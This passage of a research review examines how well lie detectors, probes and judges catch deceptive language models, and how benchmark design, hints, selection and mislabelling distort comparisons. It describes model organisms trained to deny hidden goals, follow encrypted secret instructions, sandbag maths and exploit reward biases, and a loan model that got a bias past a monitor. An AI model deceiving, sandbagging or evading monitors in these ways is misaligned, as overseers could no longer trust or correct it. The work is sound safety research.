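The organisers' judge beats their probe by 22 points on Iris, while both are close to chance on Notus. EleutherAI's black-box method is designed to check facts. The judge first answers the question without seeing the suspect's reply, then lists the factual claims in the reply, and finally decides whether the reply is honest or deceptive. EleutherAI suspects that most of the contest's lies concerned world knowledge, but it did not know what the validation sets contained. Another team, SAIN Groningen, overtook EleutherAI on the last day, scoring about 0.95 in the black-box track and 0.97 in the white-box track. All these scores are from validation,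 because the organisers had not yet announced the hidden test results when EleutherAI wrote.

In a separate experiment, EleutherAI showed that a judge can do better than chance even when the reply contains no evidence. The researchers put several hundred trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B five times each, then kept 60 that it always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. They paired every question with the same polite "I don't know", which was a lie for the first 60 questions and true for the rest. Three judges from different model families scored between 0.66 and 0.76.

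The judges were apparently using their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew. Whether Qwen 3.5 9B could correctly answer a question predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82. If each answer counts as either right or wrong, Qwen's success rate was about 64 percentage points higher on the questions that Gemma knew. Among questions with the same result on the test of the judge's own knowledge, EleutherAI found no separation between the labels beyond what chance could explain.

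A judge that wins in this way has a real advantage on lies about shared facts, but not on lies about something only the suspect knows, such as a secret instruction. The advantage should also shrink as suspects know more than their judges, a problem EleutherAI raises for the supervision of more capable models.

### Unequal access

The choice of judge can be as important as access to a model's internals. In the first week of Aletheia's Quest, one team's black-box detector reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for EleutherAI's, and beat every white-box entry. The organisers later disqualified it because it used a stronger judge than the rules allowed. Without that rule, reading internals would have seemed not worth the trouble, judging by the early leaderboard. Even when strong judges are banned, a setting where the suspect writes out its reasoning favours a chain-of-thought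 judge, and a generous time limit favours a slow method.

Auditors may also receive hints about what they are looking for. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025), a red team trained pairs of similar models, one in each pair with a hidden bad behaviour. A blue team then had to identify the bad model, sometimes with hints. In the first of six rounds, the models classified images, and the bad one labelled any picture with a small red triangle as a truck. The blue team's best method compared how much each model's performance dropped when images were slightly altered to cause errors.

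One method chose correctly for 82% of pairs without hints. When a hint revealed that trucks were overrepresented in the bad model's training data and the blue team looked only at trucks, the method's accuracy rose to 100%. The same hint did not help another method, which added random noise to the images and went from 58% to 54%. The gap between the two methods grew from 24 to 46 percentage points because the hint could be used with only the first. A third method chose correctly for 11 of 15 pairs, but with so few pairs its true accuracy could easily be 50% or 90%.

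In the later rounds, the blue team examined language models. The sixth model had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter. The blue team discovered this only after strong hints, by comparing how well the two models predicted book titles. Standard benchmarks had not helped. If a method requires a guess about the topic, hints may make it look excellent when it would otherwise look useless.

The blue team always had both models of a pair, and could sometimes identify the bad one by comparing them. In the fourth round, the red team used LoRA, a technique that adds small modules to a model, to train one model to give false medical advice. Only the bad model had these modules, so its architecture was enough to identify it. Balappanawar and colleagues acknowledge that this was unintended. An auditor who has the model from before training can make similar comparisons, which may pick up subtler traces that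 narrow training leaves in the weights.

A setting also favours a method that was tuned on similar cases. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained probes to detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets. The AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. A classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, so the probes may have learned to recognise datasets as well as attacks. A judge with no training on these datasets and an AUROC of 0.95 in both tests would score below the probes in the first test but above them in the second.

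Something similar may have happened in Aletheia's Quest. Of the 23 development datasets that EleutherAI lists, 19 came from Qwen models and only one from a Nemotron model. The organisers' follow-up probe scored 0.989 on Iris with Qwen, beating the judge's 0.964, but only 0.479 with Nemotron. If the organisers trained the probe on these datasets, its training data included far more from Qwen than from Nemotron. Three model families are too few to establish whether this explains the difference in scores.

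Tuning can involve the prompt as well as the training data. Fomin tried four prompts for a judge, and it caught between 11% and 93% of attacks hidden in outside text such as emails, with false positive rates from 1.4% to 18.9%. For deception probes, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) attributes 70.6% of the variation in performance to the choice of system prompt and only 2.5% to the training data. A carefully tuned new method may therefore beat a baseline whose prompt nobody tried to improve.

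Trying many versions on the test cases also inflates the best score. Suppose a researcher tests 20 versions of a new detector on 200 cases, and every version has a true accuracy of 80%. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of them will score about 85% on average, so it will seem to beat an equally good baseline that she tested once. The inflation is smaller if the versions tend to make the same mistakes. EleutherAI produced about 290 detector modules during the contest. It tested its methods on 28 kinds of deception data because it could no longer learn much from small gains on the leaderboard.

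### Cases selected by one method's output

Dropping the cases that an existing method gets right can severely bias the comparison. Suppose the existing method and a new one each catch 50 of 100 lies, independently. Both catch 25 of the lies, each catches another 25 alone, and 25 escape both. If a researcher drops the 50 lies that the existing method catches, it scores 0 out of the remaining 50 and the new method scores 25.

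| Lies that the researcher keeps | Number | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| Those the first method missed | 50 | 0% | 50% |
| Those the first method caught | 50 | 100% | 50% |

The two methods are equally good, but the researcher can make either one look better by choosing which half of the lies to keep. This selection causes the bias, so collecting more lies in the same way won't remove it.

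Testing only on lies that one method missed also lowers the scores of similar methods. Suppose two methods each catch 50 of 100 lies, and 40 of the lies they catch are the same. The second method then catches only 10 of the 50 lies that the first missed, or 20%. An unrelated third method that also catches half of all lies would score 50% on the same lies and seem far better than the second.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) used one model to filter easy items out of language benchmarks, then ranked several models on what remained. The filtered set could be unfairly hard for models built on the same pretrained model as the filter. On two of the benchmarks, the strongest filters also narrowed the scores to a range of about 35% to 45%, so a few answers could change a model's rank.

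Researchers can also select cases by accident. A researcher who uses a judge to discard unclear transcripts probably removes cases that similar judges would find difficult. Confirming lies from the model's written reasoning favours a method that reads the same reasoning. Reviewing only the cases a monitor flagged hides the ones it missed.

### Realistic access and equal access

Methods don't have equal access in real deployments either, so someone choosing a monitor may not want a comparison that equalises it. One commenter on CeSIA's post made a similar point about jailbreaks, arguing that ordinary users rarely use them, so flagging a harmless request inside one does little damage. If the model already refuses direct harmful questions, detecting jailbreak templates can help against unsophisticated attackers. CeSIA's side replied that people also use convoluted prompts for harmless purposes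 such as writing fiction. Who is right depends largely on how common these harmless convoluted prompts are in real traffic.

To find the best system for a particular use, a researcher should give each method the access it would have in that use and count its costs. One commenter pointed out that using a model to monitor itself roughly doubles the computing cost of a deployment. In this kind of comparison, a clue is legitimate if it will still be present in use. Jailbreak templates may be, but a researcher's instruction to lie will not, so the length of that instruction is not a legitimate clue.

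To find out which method extracts more from the same information, researchers need to give both methods equal access, including the same hints, and put similar effort into tuning them. They can't find this out from a system comparison. EleutherAI's white-box method was mostly its black-box method with signals from the suspect's internals added, and the average AUROC rose from 0.926 to 0.945. This gain of 0.019 is an estimate of how much the extra access helped that system, but it doesn't show that probes are better than judges. On Notus with Nemotron, adding the internal signals lowered the score from 0.923 to 0.905.

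Fomin provides an example where choosing a detector for a particular agent differs from comparing the methods themselves. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, could not check for attacks on agents because it can't take descriptions of an agent's tools as input. Fomin's probe on a Llama model caught 91.5% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 3.7%, which is a good reason to prefer it for an agent that runs on that model. A fairer test of the methods compares the probe with a judge that used the same Llama model and could read the tool descriptions. The judge caught only 21.5% of the attacks, at a slightly higher false positive rate, but unlike the probe, it had not been trained on thousands of other malicious prompts. The probe's advantage also depended on the model, since a probe on the much smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the same attacks.

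## How can researchers know that the behaviour to be detected is really there?

If a researcher labels an answer as a lie because they misjudged what the model believed, a detector that correctly classifies the answer as honest will be marked wrong. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main obstacle to progress on detectors is a lack of examples of strategic deception with labels that researchers can trust.

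They concentrate on strategic deception because developers have other tools for much of the other misbehaviour. Flattery, for instance, shows in a model's behaviour, so developers can measure it and train against it. But a strategically deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well for as long as anyone is watching.

### Reflex or strategy?

Smith and colleagues adapt a scale from research on animals, which deceive with very different amounts of thought. A stick insect can't help looking like a twig. An opossum plays dead by instinct, but only when it feels threatened. A dog may have learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner thinks. Unlike these animals, a poker player deceives strategically. She bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe, and she would play differently against someone else.

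Language models can also act by reflex. Pacchiardi and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers whenever the user was called Alice. Its answers might mislead Alice, but the model is probably producing a trained response rather than trying to make her believe anything in particular.

A model trained to assess loan applications is a harder case. One copy of the model summarised each application, and another made the decision from the summary. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got the bias past the monitor. It might have planned this or just picked up a habit of writing harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues would guess that it was a habit because the training was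 so narrow, but they say that only further investigation could show which it was.

Such an investigation would change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes too. If the dog keeps whining even when its owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably acting from habit. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, had already argued that a strategic deceiver would act differently if the world were different, so a model trained always to say that the sky is green is not a strategic deceiver.

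A comparison that mixes reflexes with strategic deception could rank the methods wrongly. A detector that responds only to deceptive planning would correctly ignore the model that misleads Alice. But if the researcher has labelled that model's answers as deception, the detector will score lower than a cruder one that flags any false statement.

### Roleplay or deception?

Developers train their assistants to be honest, so researchers often get them to lie by placing them in an invented situation. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) puts a model under pressure to say something false, then asks about the same proposition three times without the pressure. A second model judges which side each answer takes. The benchmark counts a lie if the answers without pressure agree with one another and contradict the answer under pressure. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes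 the benchmark as having more than 1,500 examples in six categories. In one category, the system prompt supplies the facts and encourages the model to misrepresent them, so the benchmark doesn't ask separately what the model believes.

Smith and colleagues discuss an example from that category. The system prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who guards classified documents under the White House and who alone knows about an incident. When the president came to inspect and asked about a breach, Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure. It also described itself snapping to attention, with a face that hid the adrenaline in its veins. MASK would label this response dishonest, but Gemini seems to have been writing a scene, and novelists write false sentences without deceiving their readers.

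To test whether models find such prompts realistic, Smith and colleagues showed several Google models the system prompts from MASK and asked whether they would be likely to encounter them in deployment. For comparison, they did the same with system prompts from real users of LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. Every model except the small Gemma 3 27B rated most categories of MASK prompts as much less plausible than the real prompts. Because a yes-or-no question about realism might itself make a model suspicious, the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of each prompt's writer. It very often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine learning engineer for the MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones.

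These results show that the larger models can recognise the prompts as artificial when asked. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the models had it in mind while answering. The stage directions in Gemini's reply are better evidence about that, although they come from a single example.

Another case comes from an early version of a dataset called Harm Pressure. The user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help him make a biological weapon and a wrong one will make his project fail, and demands a single letter in reply. The dataset labels a wrong letter as deception if the model answers correctly when the prompt doesn't mention a weapon. Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's goal. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to tell him so. Smith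 and colleagues suggest that Gemma was compromising between refusing and obeying the demand for one letter. They also allow that it may have wanted to deceive the user but not been capable enough to hold back the disclaimer. The dataset's creators have since toned down the prompts, and other models may have interpreted the original ones differently. Researchers who borrow a setting should therefore read some of their own model's answers before trusting the labels.

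The difference between playing a liar and being one may also be less clear for a language model than for a person. An actor has a self apart from the role, and would drop the role in an emergency. A model's honest assistant persona is itself a product of training, and may just be the character it plays most often. For safety, it matters most whether the model would drop the deceptive role if the stakes were real. Researchers can't easily test this without real stakes, because the model may assume that any staged emergency is also fiction.

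### Prompts that change what the model believes

In many settings, researchers establish what a model believes in one conversation and assume that it believes the same thing in another. Smith and colleagues found a case where this assumption looks doubtful. When they told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another developer's model, it described itself as Qwen. Since it normally says that it is Gemini, a researcher might label these answers as lies.

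After a MASK prompt, the follow-up "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" almost always made Gemini return to its real identity. After the Qwen prompt, Gemini did so only after long interrogation with convincing evidence, or after prompts that resembled jailbreaks. Models also rated the Qwen prompts as far more plausible than the MASK prompts. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case Gemini was honestly mistaken.

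They think Gemini was not just obeying its system prompt, because when the prompt told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it gave up the pretence on request. This control does not settle the question, because an instruction to pretend implies that the pretence can end, while "You are Qwen" does not. A model that merely followed both instructions closely might behave in the same way. Either way, the answers can't safely be called lies.

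Questioning a model usually reveals what it believes well enough, if its answers stay the same when the questions are rephrased. But a model that is keeping up a lie will lie in these answers too. The researcher then has to infer its belief from how it behaves in other contexts, where it may believe something different. People often reveal a lie by what they do, as when someone who denies having a key unlocks the door, but a model that only chats takes no actions that could reveal its lie in this way.

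### Three ways round the problem

A researcher could ignore intentions and ask only whether the model said something it believes to be false. Such statements are much easier to produce than strategic deception, and an auditor could run a detector for them on a suspect model's answers about its own plans. Smith and colleagues like this approach but think it runs into versions of the same three problems. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger may know that its answers are false, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. It is unclear whether a line spoken in character counts as a falsehood. And if a prompt changes what the model believes, a statement that looked like a known falsehood is actually sincere.

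The model's written reasoning is another source of labels. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user and then does so, few people would dispute the label. But a researcher who labels from the reasoning alone will mark deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intent. She then can't tell whether a detector catches deception in general or only deception that the model has put into words. Current models find it hard to carry out a complicated deception without reasoning in writing. Later ones may do more of the reasoning within a single step of computation, write it in code, or reason without using language.

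Researchers can't assume that a model holds a belief just because they trained it to. Smith and colleagues began their project hoping that they could, but lost much of that hope. Ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does, so training it to lie more may only give it new automatic responses. Training on invented documents can change beliefs, but researchers still have to confirm the change with the same tests they would use on any other model. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer check by asking it.

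A researcher can look for a belief that affects what the model does. Cooney and colleagues, for example, check that their gender model responds differently to men and women. This narrows the choice of beliefs, and even this behaviour might be roleplay.

Smith and colleagues also consider studying deception that nobody planted, which avoids some of these doubts but brings its own labelling difficulties. A researcher could instead test on simple lies and hope that the result carries over to strategic deception, but she would need some real examples of strategic deception to find out whether it does. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, give a reason for caution. They trained detectors on lies that open-source models had generated themselves, and on unfamiliar kinds of cases these detectors barely beat models that were only given a prompt.

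### Measuring a belief

Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher who gave Smith and colleagues detailed comments on their paper, agrees that the work is slow and easy to get wrong. He is more hopeful about detecting known falsehoods. He thinks that for many factual statements, though not all, there is a clear fact about whether a model believes them, and that researchers can measure it. As an example, he cites a study he supervised with Rowan Wang.

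In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in language models and measured how deeply the models believed them. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Their most successful method was to train Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents consistent with the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this with stating the fact in a system prompt and with editing the model's weights directly.

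They tested the belief in three ways. First, they checked whether it affected related tasks. A model that believes in the higher temperature should use it when writing code for a smart oven, and should take it into account when estimating how much a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Second, they challenged the belief, for example by telling the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, or by having another model argue against the belief for four turns. Third, they trained a probe to separate ordinary true statements from false ones and applied it to the implanted claim.

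Across 24 facts, the models mostly kept the beliefs they had learned from documents, applying them in related tasks and defending them in debate. Giving Qwen3-32B up to about 1,200 tokens to reason made little difference. The models also applied facts asserted in a system prompt to related tasks, but often abandoned them when challenged. Yet the probe classified most of the prompted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A researcher relying on the probe alone would have concluded that the prompt had changed the model's beliefs, the opposite of what they would have concluded from the debate.

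The tests also gave conflicting results for some claims that contradict basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. There is no single answer to whether this model believes the law, so its statements about gravity would make poor test cases for a lie detector.

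Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter probe on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They put 20 false and 20 true facts into the model and looked for any linear signal that separated true from false on facts left out of the probe's training. The probe failed on the most plausible falsehoods, including every one about events after the model's training data ended. It identified most of the others as false, but this need not mean that the model disbelieved them. The invented documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up a trace of that.

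A researcher has good reason to label a model's denial of a fact as a lie if the model still relies on that fact in related tasks and continues to do so when challenged. This test works best for facts with many consequences. It gives little evidence of what the model was trying to achieve by denying the fact.

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) counts a statement as a lie if the model that wrote it believes it to be false. The model need not intend to mislead anyone or have the falsehood in mind at that moment. By this definition, a model lies if it names Toronto as the capital of France because the user asked for a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues chose the definition because it covers exactly the false statements that one could in principle detect using the model alone, without knowing more than it does.

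The definition removes much of the difficulty about reflexes and roleplay, because a falsehood produced by reflex or in a role now counts if it contradicts the model's beliefs. Beliefs that change with the context remain a problem, and Wang and colleagues list them as an ambiguous case. They therefore answer Smith and colleagues partly by changing what is to be detected. Labels based on this definition are good enough for comparing detectors of such falsehoods, but the comparison does not show which detector would do best on a model that lies in pursuit of a goal.

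### What wrong labels do to a comparison

Suppose that a share e of the cases in each labelled class is wrong, and that the labelling errors have nothing to do with the detector's errors. Among the answers labelled as lies, 1 − e really are lies, and the detector flags them at its true positive rate. The rest are honest, and it flags them at its false positive rate. The same reasoning applies to the answers labelled as honest. Averaging the two classes gives

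observed balanced accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true balanced accuracy.

With e = 0.2, a detector with a true balanced accuracy of 0.90 appears to score 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.74, and one with 0.70 appears to score 0.62. A perfect detector would get 0.80. The better detector still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, and both scores move towards 0.5, where random variation is larger. If half the cases are lies and half are honest answers, the usual formula for separate samples implies that a researcher would need about 59 cases per method to detect the difference with correct labels, and about 230 with these labels. AUROC shrinks towards 0.5 by the same formula as balanced accuracy.

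A researcher who knew e could recover the true score by subtracting e from the observed score and dividing by 1 − 2e. But she would have to know e quite accurately, because an observed score of 0.74 implies a true score of 0.80 if 10% of the labels are wrong and 0.98 if 25% are.

Wrong labels distort the results much more when the researcher measures how many lies a detector catches at a strict limit on false alarms. Suppose again that 20% of each class is mislabelled, and that a detector gives every lie a higher score than every honest answer. If it may flag only 1% of the answers labelled honest, it can flag only a twentieth of the lies mislabelled as honest. The same threshold flags a twentieth of the correctly labelled lies, so this perfect detector seems to catch only 4% of lies. Even if only 2% of each class were mislabelled, it would seem to catch just 49%.

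Random labelling errors don't change the expected ranking of the detectors, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. Errors that correlate with the evidence one detector uses may reverse the ranking. Suppose a model gives 100 honest answers and tells 100 lies, and reveals 60 of the lies in its written reasoning. A researcher who labels the answers from the reasoning will mark those 60 as lies and the other 140 as honest. A chain-of-thought judge flags the same 60 and nothing else. A probe catches 90% of the revealed lies and 90% of the hidden ones, and wrongly flags 10% of the honest answers.

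| Method | Balanced accuracy with correct labels | Balanced accuracy with labels from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Probe | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The probe catches 36 lies that the judge misses, but under the faulty labels all 36 count as false alarms. Collecting more cases would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong ranking of the methods.

Smith and colleagues found labelling errors in MASK that also follow a pattern. In one example, the model answers questions for a church whose staff know there are rodents in the building. When asked about the rodents, it admits that the staff are aware of a minor pest problem, but adds two invented details, that the animals stay well away from the sanctuary and that a pest control firm is dealing with them. MASK labels the reply honest because it checks only whether the model denied that the staff knew about the rodents.

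Smith and colleagues had another model read whole transcripts and decide whether they contained lies. Its verdicts often differed from the MASK labels, even where the prompt stated all the relevant facts, and when the researchers inspected the disagreements, they frequently sided with the model. Labels like these penalise a detector for noticing invented details. But replacing them with the second model's verdicts would give that model a score of 100% by definition, and would probably inflate the scores of similar judges. The errors matter less for MASK's original purpose, which was to compare how often different models lie, because a large difference between two models should still show.

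Researchers can use games to test a lie detector without labelling any statement. In a game where lying well helps a player to win, two equally skilled models should each win half the time. If one of them gets a lie detector and starts to win more often, the detector is useful. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* suggests games such as Liar's Poker and Among Us, and reports that participants had a lower opinion of transcripts in which a model lies on instruction.

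Smith and colleagues also suggest such games, but expect some difficulties. In Werewolf, where some players have a secret role that gives them reason to lie, a detector could do well by recognising the role rather than the lies. Current models may also need a private scratchpad to lie competently, and a detector that can read the scratchpad would easily detect the lies. The method also requires many games, about 780 for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the win rate from 50% to 55%.

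### A hard behaviour or an absent one?

If every detector scores near chance on a model organism, the detectors may be unable to catch its lies. But the organism may not be lying at all, because it believes what it says or has no beliefs on the matter. In that case, the setting is faulty and the scores are not evidence against the detectors.

Researchers can't tell from the scores alone whether the detector is weak or some of the supposed lies are sincere answers. Suppose a detector flags 24 of 100 supposed lies and 4 of 100 honest controls, for a balanced accuracy of 0.60. All 100 may be lies, of which it catches 24%. Or only 25 may be lies, of which it catches 21, and it also flags 3 of the 75 sincere answers, the same 4% rate as on the honest controls. Both explanations predict the same scores, however many cases the researcher adds.

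The researcher can tell these cases apart with evidence of the hidden knowledge that doesn't depend on the detectors under test. She can give the model tasks that it could do only if it had the knowledge it denies. If the model succeeds on tasks matched to at least 90 of the 100 denials, most of the denials are probably lies, and the detector is catching at most 24 of 90, or 27%. If the model does no better on these tasks than one without the special training, she has no grounds for saying that the detector missed anything. The tasks should be as similar as possible to the conversation in which the model makes its denials, because its beliefs may change with the context.

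The quality of this evidence varies greatly across the settings that Wang and colleagues use. It is strongest for a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that they trained to follow secret instructions and deny having any. They encrypted the instructions by shifting each letter 19 places in the alphabet. The model also followed encrypted instructions it had not seen in training, so it must be able to read them. If a detector finds nothing wrong when the model denies knowing of such an instruction, the detector has very probably failed.

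In another setting, Wang and colleagues trained the same model to solve maths problems as badly as a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The model might have believed its wrong answers, so they quoted its solutions back to it, still without the password, and asked whether they contained false statements. Its ratings separated wrong solutions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.87. In a less direct test, they let the model continue the conversation after each solution. It said its solution was wrong after 77% of wrong solutions and 40% of correct ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of only (0.77 + 0.60) / 2, or about 0.69. These results show that the model can recognise its errors, but not that it made them knowingly, since people often find mistakes on rereading that they didn't notice while writing. However, the definition Wang and colleagues use doesn't require the model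 to have made its errors knowingly.

The evidence is weakest for a model trained to exploit known biases of the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. For instance, it puts chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. The model would have to know something about its own goals, and although researchers have induced it to write text that suggests it does, Wang and colleagues are unsure how much it understands. They therefore don't know the highest possible detection score, so a low score could mean that the detectors are poor or that there is little for them to find.

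Researchers can also show that a model knew the truth by getting it to answer honestly. Wang and colleagues trained their models on examples of honesty from unrelated situations and added a prompt that encouraged honesty. Together these raised the average rate of honest answers across the five settings from 27% to 65%. Neither the training nor the prompt contained the facts that the models had been lying about, so the models must already have known them. Training on code or ordinary web text had a clearly smaller effect, so the whole increase is unlikely to have come from further training simply making the models forget how to lie.

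A confession alone is weaker evidence. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and concealment. It confessed on 17% to 27% of the questions, depending on the dataset, although nobody had trained these behaviours into it. If a model organism built on Llama confesses a quarter of the time, it may be no more self-aware than the model it came from. Researchers therefore need a control model without the added training when they test for the behaviour, as well as when they test the detectors.

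Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and, in most of them, found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They point out that this also makes detectors' successes hard to interpret. A probe that separates such a model's denials from its other answers may have found only a trace of the training that produced the denials.

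Checking a model's beliefs more strictly gives researchers cleaner labels, because they leave out the cases they can't verify, but it may also remove the lies that would have been hardest to detect. This is hard to avoid because, as Cooney and colleagues note, showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a kind of lie detection. Whoever builds the test can therefore include only lies that are detectable in some circumstances. A model might also hide a belief so well that it fails every test for it.

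## Does the ranking of lie detectors survive a change from instructed to trained lying?

In the most direct test of this, Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran the same four lie detectors on models they had told to lie and on models they had trained to lie. All four did worse on trained lying, three of them much worse. It is less clear whether their ranking changed, because that depends on which results for instructed lying one uses and on whether one scores the detectors by their verdicts or by how well they separate lies from honest answers.

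### The four detectors

The chain-of-thought judge is GPT-5.5 Pro. Under its prompt, an honest mistake does not count as a lie, so the judge needs both a false answer and signs of what the model believed.

The Apollo probe is named after Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation whose researchers published it in February 2025. To train it, Cooney and colleagues give a model factual statements with the last five words removed, under a system prompt to be either honest or deceptive. The probe learns to distinguish the two kinds of prompt using the model's activations just before the cut. Its training data therefore include instructions to deceive but no completed lies.

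The Unrelated Questions classifier is the follow-up method from Pacchiardi and colleagues, used here with 50 yes/no questions. It uses the difference between the model's log-probabilities for "yes" and "no" instead of coding the answers as ones and zeros.

The Did-You-Lie probe, which is new in this study, uses the model's yes-or-no answer when asked whether it has just lied. Its training examples come from models told to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. Both an honest model and a lying one can answer "no", so the probe has to learn something beyond the answer itself.

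The researchers train new probes and a new classifier for every model, including every model organism. They set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary responses.

### Instructed lying on 31 models

Cooney and colleagues tested instructed lying with their trivia test, which has 64 prompts that induce lies and 64 that encourage honesty. They ran it on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

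The ranking already varied between models in this test. On Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which don't write out their reasoning, the judge came last, with balanced accuracies between 0.52 and 0.60. The other three detectors scored between 0.70 and 0.84 on the same models. On every other model the judge came first or tied for first, usually with a score above 0.9.

The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, surely knows most of the trivia answers, so it probably noticed the false ones. But without reasoning to read, it could rarely be confident that a wrong answer was a lie and not a mistake. An answer counted as a detected lie only if the judge's confidence was at least 8 out of 10. Three of these four models are also among the five least capable on the index, so the judge may do better on more capable models partly because more of them write down their reasoning.

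### Thirteen models trained to lie

For trained lying, Cooney and colleagues built model organisms with seven hidden behaviours. They adapted four from *AuditBench*: steering users away from anything that harms animals, uncritically praising Anthropic researchers' work, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly promoting themselves. Two more organisms act on a belief about the user's gender, one that the user is female and the other that the user is male. The last underperforms on maths questions in English. They trained each behaviour into two base models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, but one of the fourteen combinations did not lie consistently enough to use.

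The researchers first wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to reason openly about it but deny it in the answer. They collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions, mixed with ordinary trivia, and had GPT-5.5 make small corrections. Then they removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the base model on the questions and corrected responses. The resulting model reasons that it knows the user is female, then tells her that it has no information about her gender.

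To check that the models held the hidden belief, the researchers discarded every response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of it. But the fine-tuning had shaped the reasoning too, so the models might have learned to express the belief without holding it. The researchers therefore also gave the gender and maths organisms unfamiliar tasks that never mention the behaviour. For instance, they asked the gender organisms to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the spelling of the verb depends on the speaker's gender, and gave the maths organisms a calculation disguised as a puzzle from a hedge-fund interview.

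The gender organisms acted on the belief in 60% of these tasks when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. An earlier organism trained to believe that the user is male did so in 49%. A model that holds the belief need not score 100%, because many of the tasks can be completed without it. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of the unfamiliar questions. There is less evidence for the seven organisms adapted from *AuditBench*, which were not given this second test.

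### How far the scores fell

Cooney and colleagues report these medians for the three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, instructed | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

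The judge scored 0.82 on trained lying. The Did-You-Lie probe goes from last of these three to first by balanced accuracy, which looks like a clear change in the ranking.

However, the starting figures don't seem to be for the models the researchers later trained. The Apollo probe's 0.85 and the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.81 match the medians over all the models in the trivia test. On the two Qwen models alone, the detectors scored as follows:

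| Detector | Qwen 3.5 27B, instructed | Qwen 3.6 27B, instructed | Organisms, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Apollo probe | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

When the two instructed columns are averaged, the detectors rank in the same order before and after training. The Did-You-Lie probe was never the weakest detector on these models, scoring about level with the Apollo probe and well ahead of Unrelated Questions. Trivia test results from the two Qwen models alone would have correctly predicted the order on trained lying, apart from the near tie, but would have greatly overestimated the scores.

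### Why the judge has an advantage

Cooney and colleagues discarded responses whose reasoning didn't reveal the hidden belief, which removed the lies that the judge was most likely to miss. They acknowledge that this favours the judge "almost by construction". They also gave the judge a further advantage by training the model organisms to spell out the secret in their reasoning, and they never told them to keep incriminating thoughts out of it.

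Reading the models' reasoning helped the judge much less in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), which enabled reasoning in three of its settings and showed it to a Claude Sonnet 3.7 judge. The judge's AUROC rose from 0.95 to 0.96 on lies from the MASK benchmark, from 0.80 to 0.84 on denials of encrypted instructions, and from 0.64 to 0.66 on deliberately bad maths. The paper describes no training that taught these models to write out what they were hiding. The judge's score of 0.82 on the Qwen organisms is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on a model that has learned to lie but not to write out what it is hiding.

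### Weaker separation or a badly placed threshold?

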